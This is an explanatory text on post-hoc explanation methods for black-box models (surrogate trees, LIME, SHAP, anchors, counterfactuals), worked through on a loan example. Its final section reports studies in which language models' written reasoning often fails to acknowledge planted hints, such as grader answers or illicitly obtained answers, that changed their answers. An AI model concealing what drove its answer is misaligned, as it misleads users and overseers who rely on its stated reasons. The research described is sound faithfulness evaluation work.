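A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a black box. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, described an early algorithm, Trepan, that imitates a neural network with a decision tree. It needs the network and the data that trained it, and works in three steps:

1. It invents cases that resemble the data and gets the network's decision on each.
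2. It grows a tree from these cases, treating the network's decisions as the right answers.
3. It compares the tree with the network on real cases that it had set aside.

The tree's fidelity is the share of cases in the third step on which it agrees with the network. Accuracy, by contrast, measures agreement with what really happened. On heart-disease records, the network was right about 84.5% of patients and the tree about 81.8%, while the tree agreed with the network 94.1% of the time. A tree that a standard algorithm built directly from the records was right about only 71.0%. A standard algorithm has few cases left by the time it chooses the lowest questions in a tree, whereas Trepan can always generate more. It used at least 1,000 cases to choose each question.

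The lender's staff could explain the network's decisions with the two-leaf loan tree, which uses only late payments. The tree agrees with the network in seven of the eight rows, so its fidelity is 87.5%. The applicant would read, "Our model generally refuses people with late payments and approves other people." The exception is someone with no late payments, no steady income and high debt, whom the network refuses. Sovrano and colleagues count a decision tree as a post-hoc method only when it stands in for another model, as this one does.

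Fidelity depends on which cases the staff invent. If one invented case in a hundred were an exceptional applicant, instead of one in eight, the same tree would have a fidelity of 99%. Trepan draws the value of each feature separately, which can produce combinations that rarely occur. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, instead fit a mixture of bell curves to the real data and draw cases from that mixture, so their invented cases cluster roughly where the real ones do. They used the method to turn a random forest that predicts diabetes risk from 384 features into a tree that data scientists could check.

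### LIME

LIME imitates the black box only in the neighbourhood of one case, where a very simple model may be good enough. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, set out the procedure:

1. Make many copies of the case and change some features in each at random.
2. Run the black box on every copy.
3. Give each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original: **weight = exp(−distance² / σ²)**. The number σ (sigma) sets the width of the neighbourhood.
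4. Fit a linear model that uses at most K features, making the weighted sum of squared differences from the black box's outputs as small as possible.

The result is a positive or negative number for each feature. In one example, a doctor sees that sneezing and a headache counted towards a prediction of flu and that the absence of fatigue counted against it.

With only eight possible loan applications, the staff can use all of them instead of sampling. Suppose each changed feature halves an application's weight. The applicant's own application then has a weight of 1, those that differ from it in one feature have 1/2, those that differ in two have 1/4, and the one that differs in all three has 1/8. The middle row below gives the best-fitting linear model for these weights, and the other rows give the models for different widths.

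| Neighbourhood | Steady income | High debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight rows count equally | +0.250 | −0.250 | −0.750 |
| Each change halves the weight | +0.222 | −0.111 | −0.778 |
| Each change cuts the weight to a tenth | +0.083 | −0.008 | −0.917 |

A letter based on the middle row would read: "Your late payments counted heavily against you and your debt counted slightly against you, while your steady income counted in your favour." In the widest neighbourhood, debt matters as much as income. In the narrowest, debt has almost no weight, because nearly all the applications closest to hers have a steady income, and debt makes no difference to applications with a steady income. If the staff set K to 1, the letter would mention only the late payments.

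Anyone building such an explanation would also have to decide what counts as a feature. For text, LIME usually switches whole words on and off, even if the network works with long lists of numbers. For photographs, it greys out patches of similar pixels. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that patches couldn't explain a model that labels any sepia-toned picture "retro", because the tint covers the whole picture.

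### SHAP

SHAP compares a model's output for one person with its average output for a comparison group, then divides the difference among that person's features. In a medical example from Padmanabhan and colleagues, the average risk is 10% and a patient's is 15%. SHAP might attribute +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medication, which add up to the 5-point difference.

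The formula comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied it to features. Imagine that a clerk knows nothing about the applicant. The clerk's best guess is the average output, which is 0.375 because the network approves three of the eight rows. The clerk then learns her features one at a time and updates the guess to the average for everyone who matches what is known so far. Each feature gets the change that it caused. The changes depend on the order, so the clerk repeats this for all six orders and takes the average:

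| Order in which the clerk learns the facts | Steady income | High debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, debt, late payments | +0.125 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Income, late payments, debt | +0.125 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Debt, income, late payments | +0.250 | −0.125 | −0.500 |
| Debt, late payments, income | 0 | −0.125 | −0.250 |
| Late payments, income, debt | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
| Late payments, debt, income | 0 | 0 | −0.375 |
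| **Average** | **+0.083** | **−0.042** | **−0.417** |

In symbols, the contribution of feature *i* is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]**

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that doesn't include *i*. The term v(S) is the average output when the features in S have the applicant's values, and |S| is the number of features in the set. The fraction with factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before *i*. With three features, it is 1/3 when no feature comes first, 1/6 for each single feature and 1/3 for both of the others. For debt this gives

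1/3 × (0.25 − 0.375) + 1/6 × (0.5 − 0.5) + 1/6 × (0 − 0) + 1/3 × (0 − 0) = −0.042

The three contributions add up to −0.375, which takes the average of 0.375 down to her output of 0. The letter would read: "Compared with the average applicant, your late payments lowered your result by 0.417 and your debt lowered it by 0.042, while your steady income raised it by 0.083."

SHAP attributes part of the refusal to her debt, although paying it off would never change the decision for someone with a steady income. Such an applicant is refused if she has late payments and approved if she has a clean record, with or without debt. The −0.042 comes entirely from the two orders in which the clerk learns about the debt first. At that point the clerk doesn't yet know that she has a steady income, and debt can decide the outcome for someone without one. SHAP therefore measures how much learning about her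 debt shifts the clerk's expectation, averaged over the possible orders, not how much she would gain by paying it off.

Lundberg and Lee chose this formula because it is the only way to write the output as a sum of contributions that has three properties. The contributions add up exactly, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's contribution doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature's effect rises or stays the same in every combination of features.

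#### Compared with whom?

The properties don't determine the comparison group, and a different group changes the numbers:

| Comparison group | Its average output | Steady income | High debt | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 0.375 | +0.083 | −0.042 | −0.417 |
| Applicants with a steady income | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.500 |
| Approved applicants | 1 | +0.056 | −0.111 | −0.944 |

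If the staff compare her with other people who have a steady income, her debt no longer counts. If they compare her with the people who got a loan, it counts for more than twice as much as in the original calculation.

The staff must also decide how to fill in the facts the clerk doesn't know yet. Once the clerk has learned of her late payments, they could average over the debts of other late payers or over the debts of all applicants. The two averages are the same in the loan example, where every combination is equally common, but they differ if late payers tend to have more debt. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP with the first average and often approximate it with the second. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes the second as widely used.

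The explanation also depends on which output the staff explain. If a model adds up points and its features vary independently, a SHAP contribution is the person's points on a feature minus the average points. American lenders can use this comparison for refusal notices. On the loan scorecard, it made debt look half as important as late payments. When SHAP explains the decision instead of the points, debt has only a tenth of the weight.

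The number of feature sets doubles with each added feature, from eight for three features to more than a million for twenty, so software usually works with a sample of the sets. Kernel SHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's shortcuts, fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but chooses the weights so that the model's coefficients are the SHAP contributions.

### Anchors

Neither LIME nor SHAP gives the reader a clear idea of which other cases an explanation applies to. LIME might show that "not" made a model rate "This movie is not bad" as positive, and a reader could then expect "not" to help in "This movie is not very good". To prevent this, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, proposed explaining a decision with an if-then rule, called an anchor, that states its own limits. Two numbers describe it:

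- **Precision** is the share of cases fitting the rule that get the same output as the person's own case.
- **Coverage** is the share of all cases that fit the rule.

The algorithm starts with an empty rule and adds one of the person's features at a time. It estimates each candidate rule's precision by running the model on sampled cases that fit the rule, and takes more samples when two candidates' estimates are too close to tell which is better. It returns the rule with the most coverage among those it finds with enough precision, usually at least 0.95.

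For the refused applicant, the candidates with one condition are "steady income", "high debt" and "late payments". The network refuses half of all applicants with a steady income, three-quarters of those with high debt and all of those with late payments. The anchor is "late payments, therefore refused", with a precision of 1 and a coverage of one half. She would read, "We refuse everyone who has late payments, whatever their income or debt." This is also her minimal sufficient reason, but an anchor, unlike a sufficient reason, can have exceptions if they are rare enough.

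Whoever sets the threshold decides how rare exceptions to the rule must be. At 0.7 instead of 0.95, "high debt, therefore refused" would also qualify, with the same coverage, even though the network approves one in four people with high debt. The algorithm must also divide features such as income or age into bands, which requires another decision. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, lists this among the method's limitations because the cut-offs can be arbitrary. One anchor for a model of loans on the Lending Club website predicted a bad loan for anyone with a credit score of 649 or less. Another predicted a good loan for scores from 649 to 699, if the loan was between $5,400 and $10,000.

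Anchors for the Lending Club models covered 17% to 29% of cases on average, depending on the type of model, but anchors for models that predict rearrest covered only 1% to 7%. Coverage is smallest for people close to the dividing line between two outputs. When a model gave a man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, his anchor needed nine conditions, including his age band, race, marital status and occupation. The main thing he can learn from a rule that long is that almost any change could have altered the prediction.

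### Counterfactual explanations

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) illustrate a counterfactual explanation with a borrower who has an income of £30,000 and is told that £45,000 would have been enough for the loan. They wanted explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or get a better one in future, and argued that none of this requires describing the model's internal logic.

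To train a network, engineers hold the past cases fixed and adjust the network. To find a counterfactual, they hold the network fixed and adjust the case, looking for an altered case x′ that makes this quantity small:

**λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

The first part measures how far the output f(x′) is from the desired output y′, and the second measures how far the altered case x′ is from the real case x. The program raises λ until the output is close enough to y′. This version uses the network's gradients, so it needs more access to the model than LIME does, but other search algorithms use only the outputs.

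The refused applicant's closest counterfactual changes one feature, and she would read, "If you had had no late payments, we would have approved you." No other single change would get her approved. An applicant who also lacks a steady income would need to have no late payments and either a steady income or low debt. If the distance d counts changed features, these two options tie, and the program needs another criterion to choose between them. Wachter and colleagues suggest offering people several different counterfactuals, partly because the closest one may involve something they can't change.

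Their experiment with data on law students shows how much the choice of distance measure affects the explanation. A network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and the score on the law school entrance test (LSAT). For one student, with an earlier grade average of 3.1 and an LSAT score of 39, the predicted grade was slightly above the mean, and the researchers searched for changes that would bring it down to the mean. With ordinary squared distance, the search cut the grade average to 1.5 but the LSAT score only to 38.4. Grade averages span only a few points while LSAT scores span dozens, so a drastic change in grades counted as a small distance. For another student, the search produced an impossible grade average of −1.6.

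They then divided the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies between students, measured as the median distance from the median, and added up the results. This measure also tends to produce counterfactuals that change few features. The first student's counterfactual became a test score of 34, with the same grades.

The program also has to be told which changes are possible. The data recorded race as 0 or 1, but the searches produced values such as 0.3 until the researchers restricted them to 0 and 1. The counterfactuals for two Black students then included changing their race to white. The students couldn't act on that, but it shows that the prediction depended on race, which could help them contest it. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that race had no effect, because it describes only one of the ways the output depends on the input.

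### From a counterfactual to recourse

Recourse has to be something the person can do. *Monetizing Explainable AI* (2023) gives the example of a rejected job applicant who would have got an interview if her CV had included the programming language Python. That counterfactual is also recourse, because she can learn Python. The loan applicant's counterfactual is less helpful, since she can't undo her late payments. Her recourse is to pay every bill on time until the lender no longer counts the old ones, and the counterfactual doesn't include how long that will take.

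Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, write that counterfactuals tell people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". One action can change several features at once. In their example, a lender approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. An applicant with a salary of $75,000 and savings of $25,000 is $25,000 short, so one counterfactual is a salary of $100,000. But if people like him save 30% of what they earn, a $10,000 raise would also add $3,000 to his savings. Because savings count five times, he would reach the threshold with that raise instead of the $25,000 raise in the counterfactual.

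A counterfactual explanation can also understate the change a person needs to make. In *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) consider a lender that requires income to exceed spending by at least one unit. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 seems to need 0.5 more income. But if she spends half of any extra income, she needs 1 more, and if she spends all of it, no pay rise will be enough.

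To calculate recourse properly, the lender therefore needs a causal model of how one feature affects another in the applicant's life. Wachter and colleagues left such models out because they considered them very difficult to build and to explain to lay people, and unnecessary for someone who only wants to check whether the lender's data about her are right.

An applicant's circumstances may also change before they reapply. Plečko and colleagues compare the applicant to a student who fails an exam, follows the advice to attend office hours and retakes it two weeks later. Her ability is probably the same, but her sleep and stress may have changed. Most methods for advising applicants ignore such changes. According to *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020), they also assume that the model stays fixed and that only the applicant's own actions change anything.

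### Which method for which reader?

Each method suits a different question and reader. For example, Padmanabhan and colleagues advise against using one patient's SHAP values to show how a feature generally relates to risk.

| Method | Question it addresses | Reader it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate tree | Roughly how does the model treat everyone? | An auditor or regulator who also has the fidelity figure |
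| LIME | Which features mattered for cases close to this one? | A professional, such as a doctor, who is weighing one output |
| SHAP | What accounts for the gap between this output and a group's average? | An analyst or trained professional who knows which group it is |
| Anchor | Which facts were enough for this output, whatever else was true? | An affected person, or a professional who wants to know when to expect the same output again |
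| Counterfactual | What small change would have led to a different decision? | An affected person who wants to check or contest the decision |
| Recourse | What can the person do now? | An affected person who plans to apply again |

The loan applicant could use both the anchor and the counterfactual. But if she loses her job before she reapplies, only the anchor will still be valid, because the counterfactual depended on her steady income.

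## When can a post-hoc explanation be believed?

A refused applicant who receives an anchor or a list of SHAP contributions usually can't run the lender's network, so she has to take the explanation on trust. Rudin argues that she shouldn't, because if an explanation matched a black box perfectly, the lender could use the explanation instead. If the lender still needs the black box, Rudin reasons, the explanation must differ from it somewhere and will mislead some of the people who receive it.

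### Must a simpler explanation be wrong?

The argument holds for surrogate models. The two-leaf loan tree, for example, is wrong about one of the eight rows. Rudin's example is a surrogate that agrees with a black box 90% of the time. A tenth of its explanations are wrong, and since nobody knows which tenth, she thinks nobody can trust the rest. A borrower would notice if the surrogate got her own decision wrong, but she couldn't tell if it gave the right decision and the wrong reason.

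But an explanation doesn't have to imitate the whole model. "We refuse everyone who has late payments" covers half of the loan table and leaves out how the lender treats people with clean records. The statement is true, even though it couldn't replace the network. Rudin's argument therefore applies only to explanations that are meant to reproduce every decision.

This reply shows only that a simple explanation *can* be true. The applicant still needs grounds for thinking that hers is, and testing a sample of cases can't provide certainty. If a lender's network refuses all of 300 randomly chosen late payers, the lender can be about 95% confident that the network approves fewer than 1% of late payers, but can't be sure that it approves none. Rudin recommends replacing black boxes with interpretable models when the stakes are high. She accepts that many post-hoc methods compute useful statistics,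 but finds the word "explanation" misleading and would call the results "summaries of predictions" or "trends".

### Right outputs, wrong features

Rudin's main example of a misleading imitation is a 2016 analysis of COMPAS by the American news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica used a linear model that included race to predict COMPAS scores, and accused COMPAS of depending on race even among people of the same age and criminal history. Rudin objects that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may not use race except indirectly, through age and criminal history.

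An invented example shows how such a mistake can arise. Suppose a secret model gives one point to anyone under 30 and no points to anyone else. In the available records, everyone in group A is either 20 or 60 years old, and everyone in group B is 40. An analyst fits this formula:

**score = 1.5 − age/40 − 0.5 × (1 for group B, 0 for group A)**

The formula gives the right score for everyone in the records, which is 1 for the 20-year-olds and 0 for the rest. Its fidelity is perfect, but it wrongly suggests that the secret model takes half a point away from people in group B. The secret model doesn't use group membership. A straight line can't match the sudden drop at 30, so the formula uses group membership to make up the difference.

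Anyone who could run the secret model could expose the error by testing one invented case. For a 40-year-old in group A, the formula gives half a point and the model gives none. Outsiders studying a secret tool often have only records, which make such an error much harder to find. Rudin argues only that COMPAS might not use race directly. It could still be biased, because a model that never uses race can give one group higher scores through features correlated with race.

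### When methods disagree

A lender that can't check an explanation directly might apply several methods and see whether they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who use LIME, SHAP and similar methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 often found that the methods disagreed. One data scientist had seen a bankruptcy count towards a loan refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

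The researchers then compared LIME, SHAP and four gradient methods on several kinds of data. One neural network predicted COMPAS risk ratings from seven features. In 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods, the two methods ranked the features in roughly opposite order for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs put the same word in the same position less than 10% of the time, even among the 11 words they ranked highest. On photographs, LIME and SHAP ranked patches of the image very similarly, with a correlation of 0.90, but two of the gradient methods ranked pixels with a correlation of only 0.001.

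Finally, they showed 25 academics and industry practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

Explanation methods can disagree without any of them being wrong. LIME and SHAP gave the loan applicant's debt different weights and the anchor left it out, but all three results were correct because each method measures something different. It would be wrong to present any one of them to her as the only reason.

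Agreement between explanation methods doesn't prove that they are faithful either. Chaszczewicz describes the objection that judging one method by its agreement with another assumes that the other is nearly perfect. Developers can also produce agreement deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes a way for them to control, during training, how much explanation methods disagree. A developer might have good reasons to want consistent explanations, but an auditor couldn't treat that consistency as independent confirmation.

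### Small changes to the person or the model

Leonelli objects that two nearly identical people can receive very different explanations for the same decision. He thinks this instability is unavoidable when a simple model approximates a complex one. Instability is a fault when the explanation changes but the model's behaviour around the person does not. Other changes are legitimate. If the loan applicant lost her steady income, the network would still refuse her, but there would be a second sufficient reason for the refusal, and a good explanation should reflect it.

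Changing the model can also change the explanation while leaving the decision the same. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, trained a linear model and a random forest on the same diabetes data. The two agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even where the predictions matched. On German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated from one model for a typical person still worked on another.

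Each of these explanations may be faithful to its own model. But the lender could have chosen either model with little effect on the predictions, so the reasons a borrower receives depend partly on that choice. In another test, on breast cancer data, Bordt and colleagues found that SHAP explanations from a model with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of a similar model trained on random labels. A sensible-looking explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned anything.

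### Models built to look innocent

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a dishonest developer can build a model that discriminates in real cases but receives harmless-looking explanations. The data covered 6,172 American defendants, 1,994 American communities and 1,000 German loan applicants. In real cases, the models used only race for the defendants and communities, and only gender for the loan applicants.

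LIME ranked an irrelevant feature first for every defendant and every community in the test data, and a harmless loan feature first for 91% of the German applicants. SHAP was somewhat harder to fool, but the simplest version of the attack still made it rank a harmless feature first in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the dataset. The models that fooled LIME still made the discriminatory decision in every test case, and those that fooled SHAP did so in 75% to 91% of cases.

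The deception worked because LIME and SHAP run a model on invented cases, many of which don't resemble any real person. A model can treat these cases differently from real applicants. Slack and colleagues designed the models to deceive, so their results don't show how often ordinary models receive misleading explanations. But a regulator can't conclude from a clean LIME or SHAP report that a lender doesn't discriminate.

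### Can SHAP predict the effect of a change?

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two inferences people often make are unsafe in general: that a positive contribution means raising the feature would raise the output, and that a contribution of zero means the feature doesn't matter.

When a model uses only income, the SHAP contribution of income is the person's output minus the average output. If an applicant's output is 0.4 and the average is 0.5, her income contributes −0.1. Two models could both give her 0.4 and have the same average, but with an extra €1,000 a year, one might give her a higher output and the other a lower one. Her SHAP explanation is the same for both models, so she can't tell from it whether a pay rise would help.

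The theorem covers every attribution method with two properties:

- **Completeness:** the contributions add up to the difference between the person's output and the average.
- **Linearity:** if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the contribution it would get from its own function alone.

SHAP has both, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from a baseline case to the real one. Suppose someone uses either method to decide whether a feature raises or lowers the output near her own case. Her worst-case chance of recognising a rise and her worst-case chance of recognising a fall can't add up to more than 1, which is no better than guessing. The proof keeps the model the same near her case and changes it far away. Those distant changes can give the feature any contribution without altering how a small change in it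 would affect her output.

This result concerns the worst case and assumes that the model can take many shapes. SHAP gives the right answer for a linear model. The theorem also requires features with many possible values, so it doesn't cover the loan example's three yes/no features. To see whether the problem arises in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether each method could identify the better direction in which to change a feature, and whether it could detect if the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method beat guessing on images.

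Another proof, in *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), shows that attributing outputs to single features can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated. Attributing outputs to groups of features can succeed in such cases.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know, then running the model on altered cases to find out. This can take many runs. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether a model responds to 5% changes in ten pixels that hold a watermark. If there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

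### What can the recipient rule out?

Günther and colleagues ask a broader question, which is whether an explanation reveals anything about how the model treats other cases. Their definition works by elimination:

1. List every model the lender might be using, given what the recipient already knows.
2. Cross out those that would have given her a different output.
3. Cross out those for which her explanation would be incorrect.

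Now draw a random sample of other people and write down every combination of outputs that the remaining models could give them. The explanation is informative if there is some chance of drawing a sample for which step 3 shortens that list. In symbols:

**Pr( F_explain on S ⊊ F_predict on S ) > 0**

F_predict is the set of models left after step 2, F_explain is the set left after step 3, and S is the sample. The symbol ⊊ means that the second list of combinations includes every combination in the first and at least one more.

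Suppose the loan applicant knows only that the lender's model gives a yes or no for each of the eight possible applications. There are 2⁸, or 256, such models, and her refusal leaves 128 of them. If she learns that the lender refuses everyone with late payments, she knows the result for three more applications, and 16 models remain. If she learns instead that she would have been approved without late payments, she knows the result for one more application, and 64 remain. Both explanations are informative because they rule out models. "We refused you because our model returned a refusal" is perfectly faithful but uninformative, because it leaves all 128.

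The theorems concern features that can take infinitely many values, such as exact income. They assume that any combination of values could occur, that the explanation is computed exactly and that the lender is honest.

| Explanation | If the model may be arbitrarily complex | Extra knowledge that makes it informative |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Uninformative | A limit on the depth of the tree |
| Anchor with exceptions | Uninformative | A limit on the depth of the tree |
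| Anchor with no exceptions | Informative | None needed |
| Gradient | Uninformative | Limits on the slope and on how fast it changes |
| Any counterfactual | Uninformative | A limit on the depth of the tree, or a limit on the slope plus the counterfactual's score |
| The closest counterfactual | Informative | None needed |

#### SHAP and anchors on trees

The form of SHAP studied here fills in unknown features from the whole population. An applicant's contributions then depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people, real or invented, who share at least one exact value with her, such as an income of €30,417. A tree of unlimited depth can put each person in a sample into a tiny leaf that contains nobody who shares a value with the applicant. It can give the people in the sample any scores and use other leaves to keep the average the same. Her SHAP explanation is therefore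 compatible with any combination of scores for the people in the sample.

A decision tree with at most ten yes-or-no questions on any path has at most 1,024 leaves. If the applicant and 1,023 other people all have different scores, each takes up a separate leaf, and none is left for adjusting her SHAP contributions. Her explanation therefore rules out some combinations of scores that were possible before she saw it.

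Anchors with exceptions fail on deep trees for a similar reason. If a lender refuses 95% of people with late payments, any ten late payers someone names might all be among the 5% it accepts. An anchor with no exceptions determines the decision for everyone it covers, however complex the model is.

Günther and colleagues judge anchors with exceptions strictly, because they count only what the recipient can rule out with certainty. It is still useful to know that a randomly chosen late payer has a 95% chance of refusal, but they leave a version based on probabilities to future research.

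#### Gradients and counterfactuals

A gradient gives the slope of the model's score at the applicant's values. If the model is a straight line, its slope and her score are enough to reconstruct the whole line. But if the line may have tiny wiggles, the slope at one point could come from a wiggle and be unrelated to the general trend. To infer the trend near her values, the recipient also has to know that the slope can change only gradually. A limit on steepness isn't enough, because the slope could still reverse one euro further on.

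An ordinary counterfactual gives the decision for only one altered case, and a complex model could decide a slightly different case the other way. Suppose an applicant learns that with an income of €40,000 she would be approved, with a score 0.2 above the cut-off. If she also knows that the score can't change by more than 0.05 per €1,000 of income, she can work out that any income between €36,000 and €44,000 would be enough, provided nothing else changes.

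The closest counterfactual needs no such limit, because if no smaller change would get her approved, she knows that the model refuses every case closer to hers than the counterfactual. Practical search programs rarely guarantee finding the closest one, so most counterfactuals that people receive still need the limit.

#### What the theorems leave open

Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem, because the negative results hold for any finite number of them, provided that the anchors don't overlap. A regulator could gather the SHAP explanation for every refusal in a year. Without a known limit on the model's complexity, those explanations would not rule out any pattern of decisions for other people that the refusals themselves hadn't already ruled out.

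The positive results are weaker than they look, because an explanation counts as informative even if it rules out only one combination of scores for a thousand people. Günther and colleagues don't measure how much information such an explanation contains, how a person could extract it, or how deep a tree can get before its explanations become useless in practice. They describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation. Their theorems also cover only tabular data.

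The results support both sides of the argument about fidelity. Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because exact anchors and closest counterfactuals are true, informative statements about models of any complexity. But the most popular methods are informative only when the recipient knows that the model is simple in some respect, and lenders seldom give applicants that information.

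### When the explainer has something to lose

Bordt and colleagues distinguish cooperative settings, such as engineers debugging their own model, from adversarial ones, where the explainer and the recipient want different things. For example, a borrower who was refused a loan may want evidence of discrimination, while the lender wants an explanation that she can't use against it. The lender also chooses the explanation method, its settings, the comparison group and the model itself.

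The lender can avoid discussing the applicant's debt without lying. If it compares her with other people who have a steady income, the SHAP contribution of her debt becomes exactly zero. Counterfactuals give the lender even more choice. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 for each person in the German credit data, so a lender could choose one that draws attention to an uncontroversial feature.

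They argue that complicated models have no single true reason for a decision, so an examiner has no standard for calling one plausible explanation wrong. This is a serious problem for SHAP and LIME, whose numbers depend on technical choices that reasonable people could make differently. It matters less for a claim about what the model would do, such as "We would have approved you if you had no late payments." Anyone who can run the model can check whether that claim is true, though the lender can still choose which true claims to make.

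### Which checks would help?

Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner who can run the model doesn't need the lender's explanations. She can test the decisions directly, for example by comparing refusal rates between groups on data she has chosen. Experiments by Slack and colleagues suggest that she should use realistic cases, since a model can behave well on artificial ones. If she also gets the source code and training data, she can find deliberate tampering and retrain the model with other settings. Even then, she can't prove that the lender's choice of method or comparison group was wrong.

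A regulator could reduce that freedom by fixing the method, its settings and the comparison group before any decisions are made. It could also require a lender to state the limits that make an explanation informative, such as the maximum depth of its trees or how fast its scores can change. Someone independent would have to verify those limits, because an applicant can't check them from her letter.

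Developers can also design a model from the start so that its outputs can be explained reliably. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes one such language model, Steerling-8B. Its developers regularly hid words during training, so the model learned to handle missing words. Removing a word to measure its effect therefore doesn't create the kind of unfamiliar case that makes LIME and SHAP unreliable. They also added a layer of concepts through which the model produces its output, so that the score for each possible next word is an exact sum of separate contributions. Some of that sum comes from a part of the model that has no human-readable labels, so a list of the named concepts would be an incomplete explanation.

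## Are a chatbot's stated reasons an explanation?

Many lay people now get explanations from a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, which writes fluent text instead of a list of numbers. Suppose the refused applicant opens the lender's chat window and types, "Why did you refuse my loan?" What she reads could be any of these:

- **A self-explanation:** the language model made the decision and now gives reasons for it.
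- **Written reasoning:** the language model wrote out its reasoning before it decided, and the lender shows her that text. Researchers call it a chain of thought.
- **A narration:** a different model made the decision, and the language model puts that model's SHAP values or rules into plain words.

The wording might be identical in all three cases, but its connection to the decision is not.

### How the reasons relate to the decision

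A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time, by calculating which continuation is likely given all the text so far. If it has refused a loan and someone asks why, it generates its answer the same way, so this self-explanation is post-hoc. The model can reuse some intermediate results from the earlier calculation, but the reasons it gives need not match whatever produced the refusal.

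Written reasoning is more closely connected to the decision, because the model uses it as input when computing its answer. But the loan application is also part of that input, so a fact in it can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes how Lanham and colleagues tested how much the answer depends on the reasoning by cutting Claude models' reasoning short or inserting mistakes into it. The effect on the answer varied considerably from task to task.

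### Planting a hint

The standard test of faithfulness plants an influence that the researchers know about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often the stated reasons acknowledge the hint.

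Turpin and colleagues introduced this type of test in 2023 and found that hints regularly changed models' answers without appearing in their reasoning. In 2025 Chen and colleagues tried six kinds of hint on two reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long reasoning before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

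Young repeated the test on 12 models whose developers have published the weights. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, and it depended on the hint:

| Hint | Share of changed answers in which the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| "You chose this answer in a previous conversation" | 35.5% |
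| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| An answer key in the question's data | 69.9% |
| The answer the automatic grader expects | 77.7% |
| An answer obtained through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

Social pressure produced the least candid reasoning. This is worrying when a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis to a chatbot and asks for its opinion. If the chatbot agrees, its reasons may look like independent confirmation when it has mainly followed the doctor's suggestion.

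### Have newer models improved?

The overall rates from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether newer models acknowledge hints more often. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Chen and colleagues' test and 74.8% in Young's. Young thinks the gap comes from more explicit hints, a broader definition of acknowledgement and possible updates to the model. The scoring method also matters, since two methods gave 69.7% and 82.6% on the same 10,276 answers. Comparisons within Young's study are safer, and the newer model scored higher in both model families where such a comparison is possible. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 89.9%, against 74.8% for R1, and Qwen3.5-27B scored 68.3%, against 56.3% for the older QwQ-32B.

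However, a lay person often sees only the final answer. Young used a cruder measure, searching the reasoning and the answers separately for words connected with the hint. Such words appeared in the reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in the answers only about 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero.

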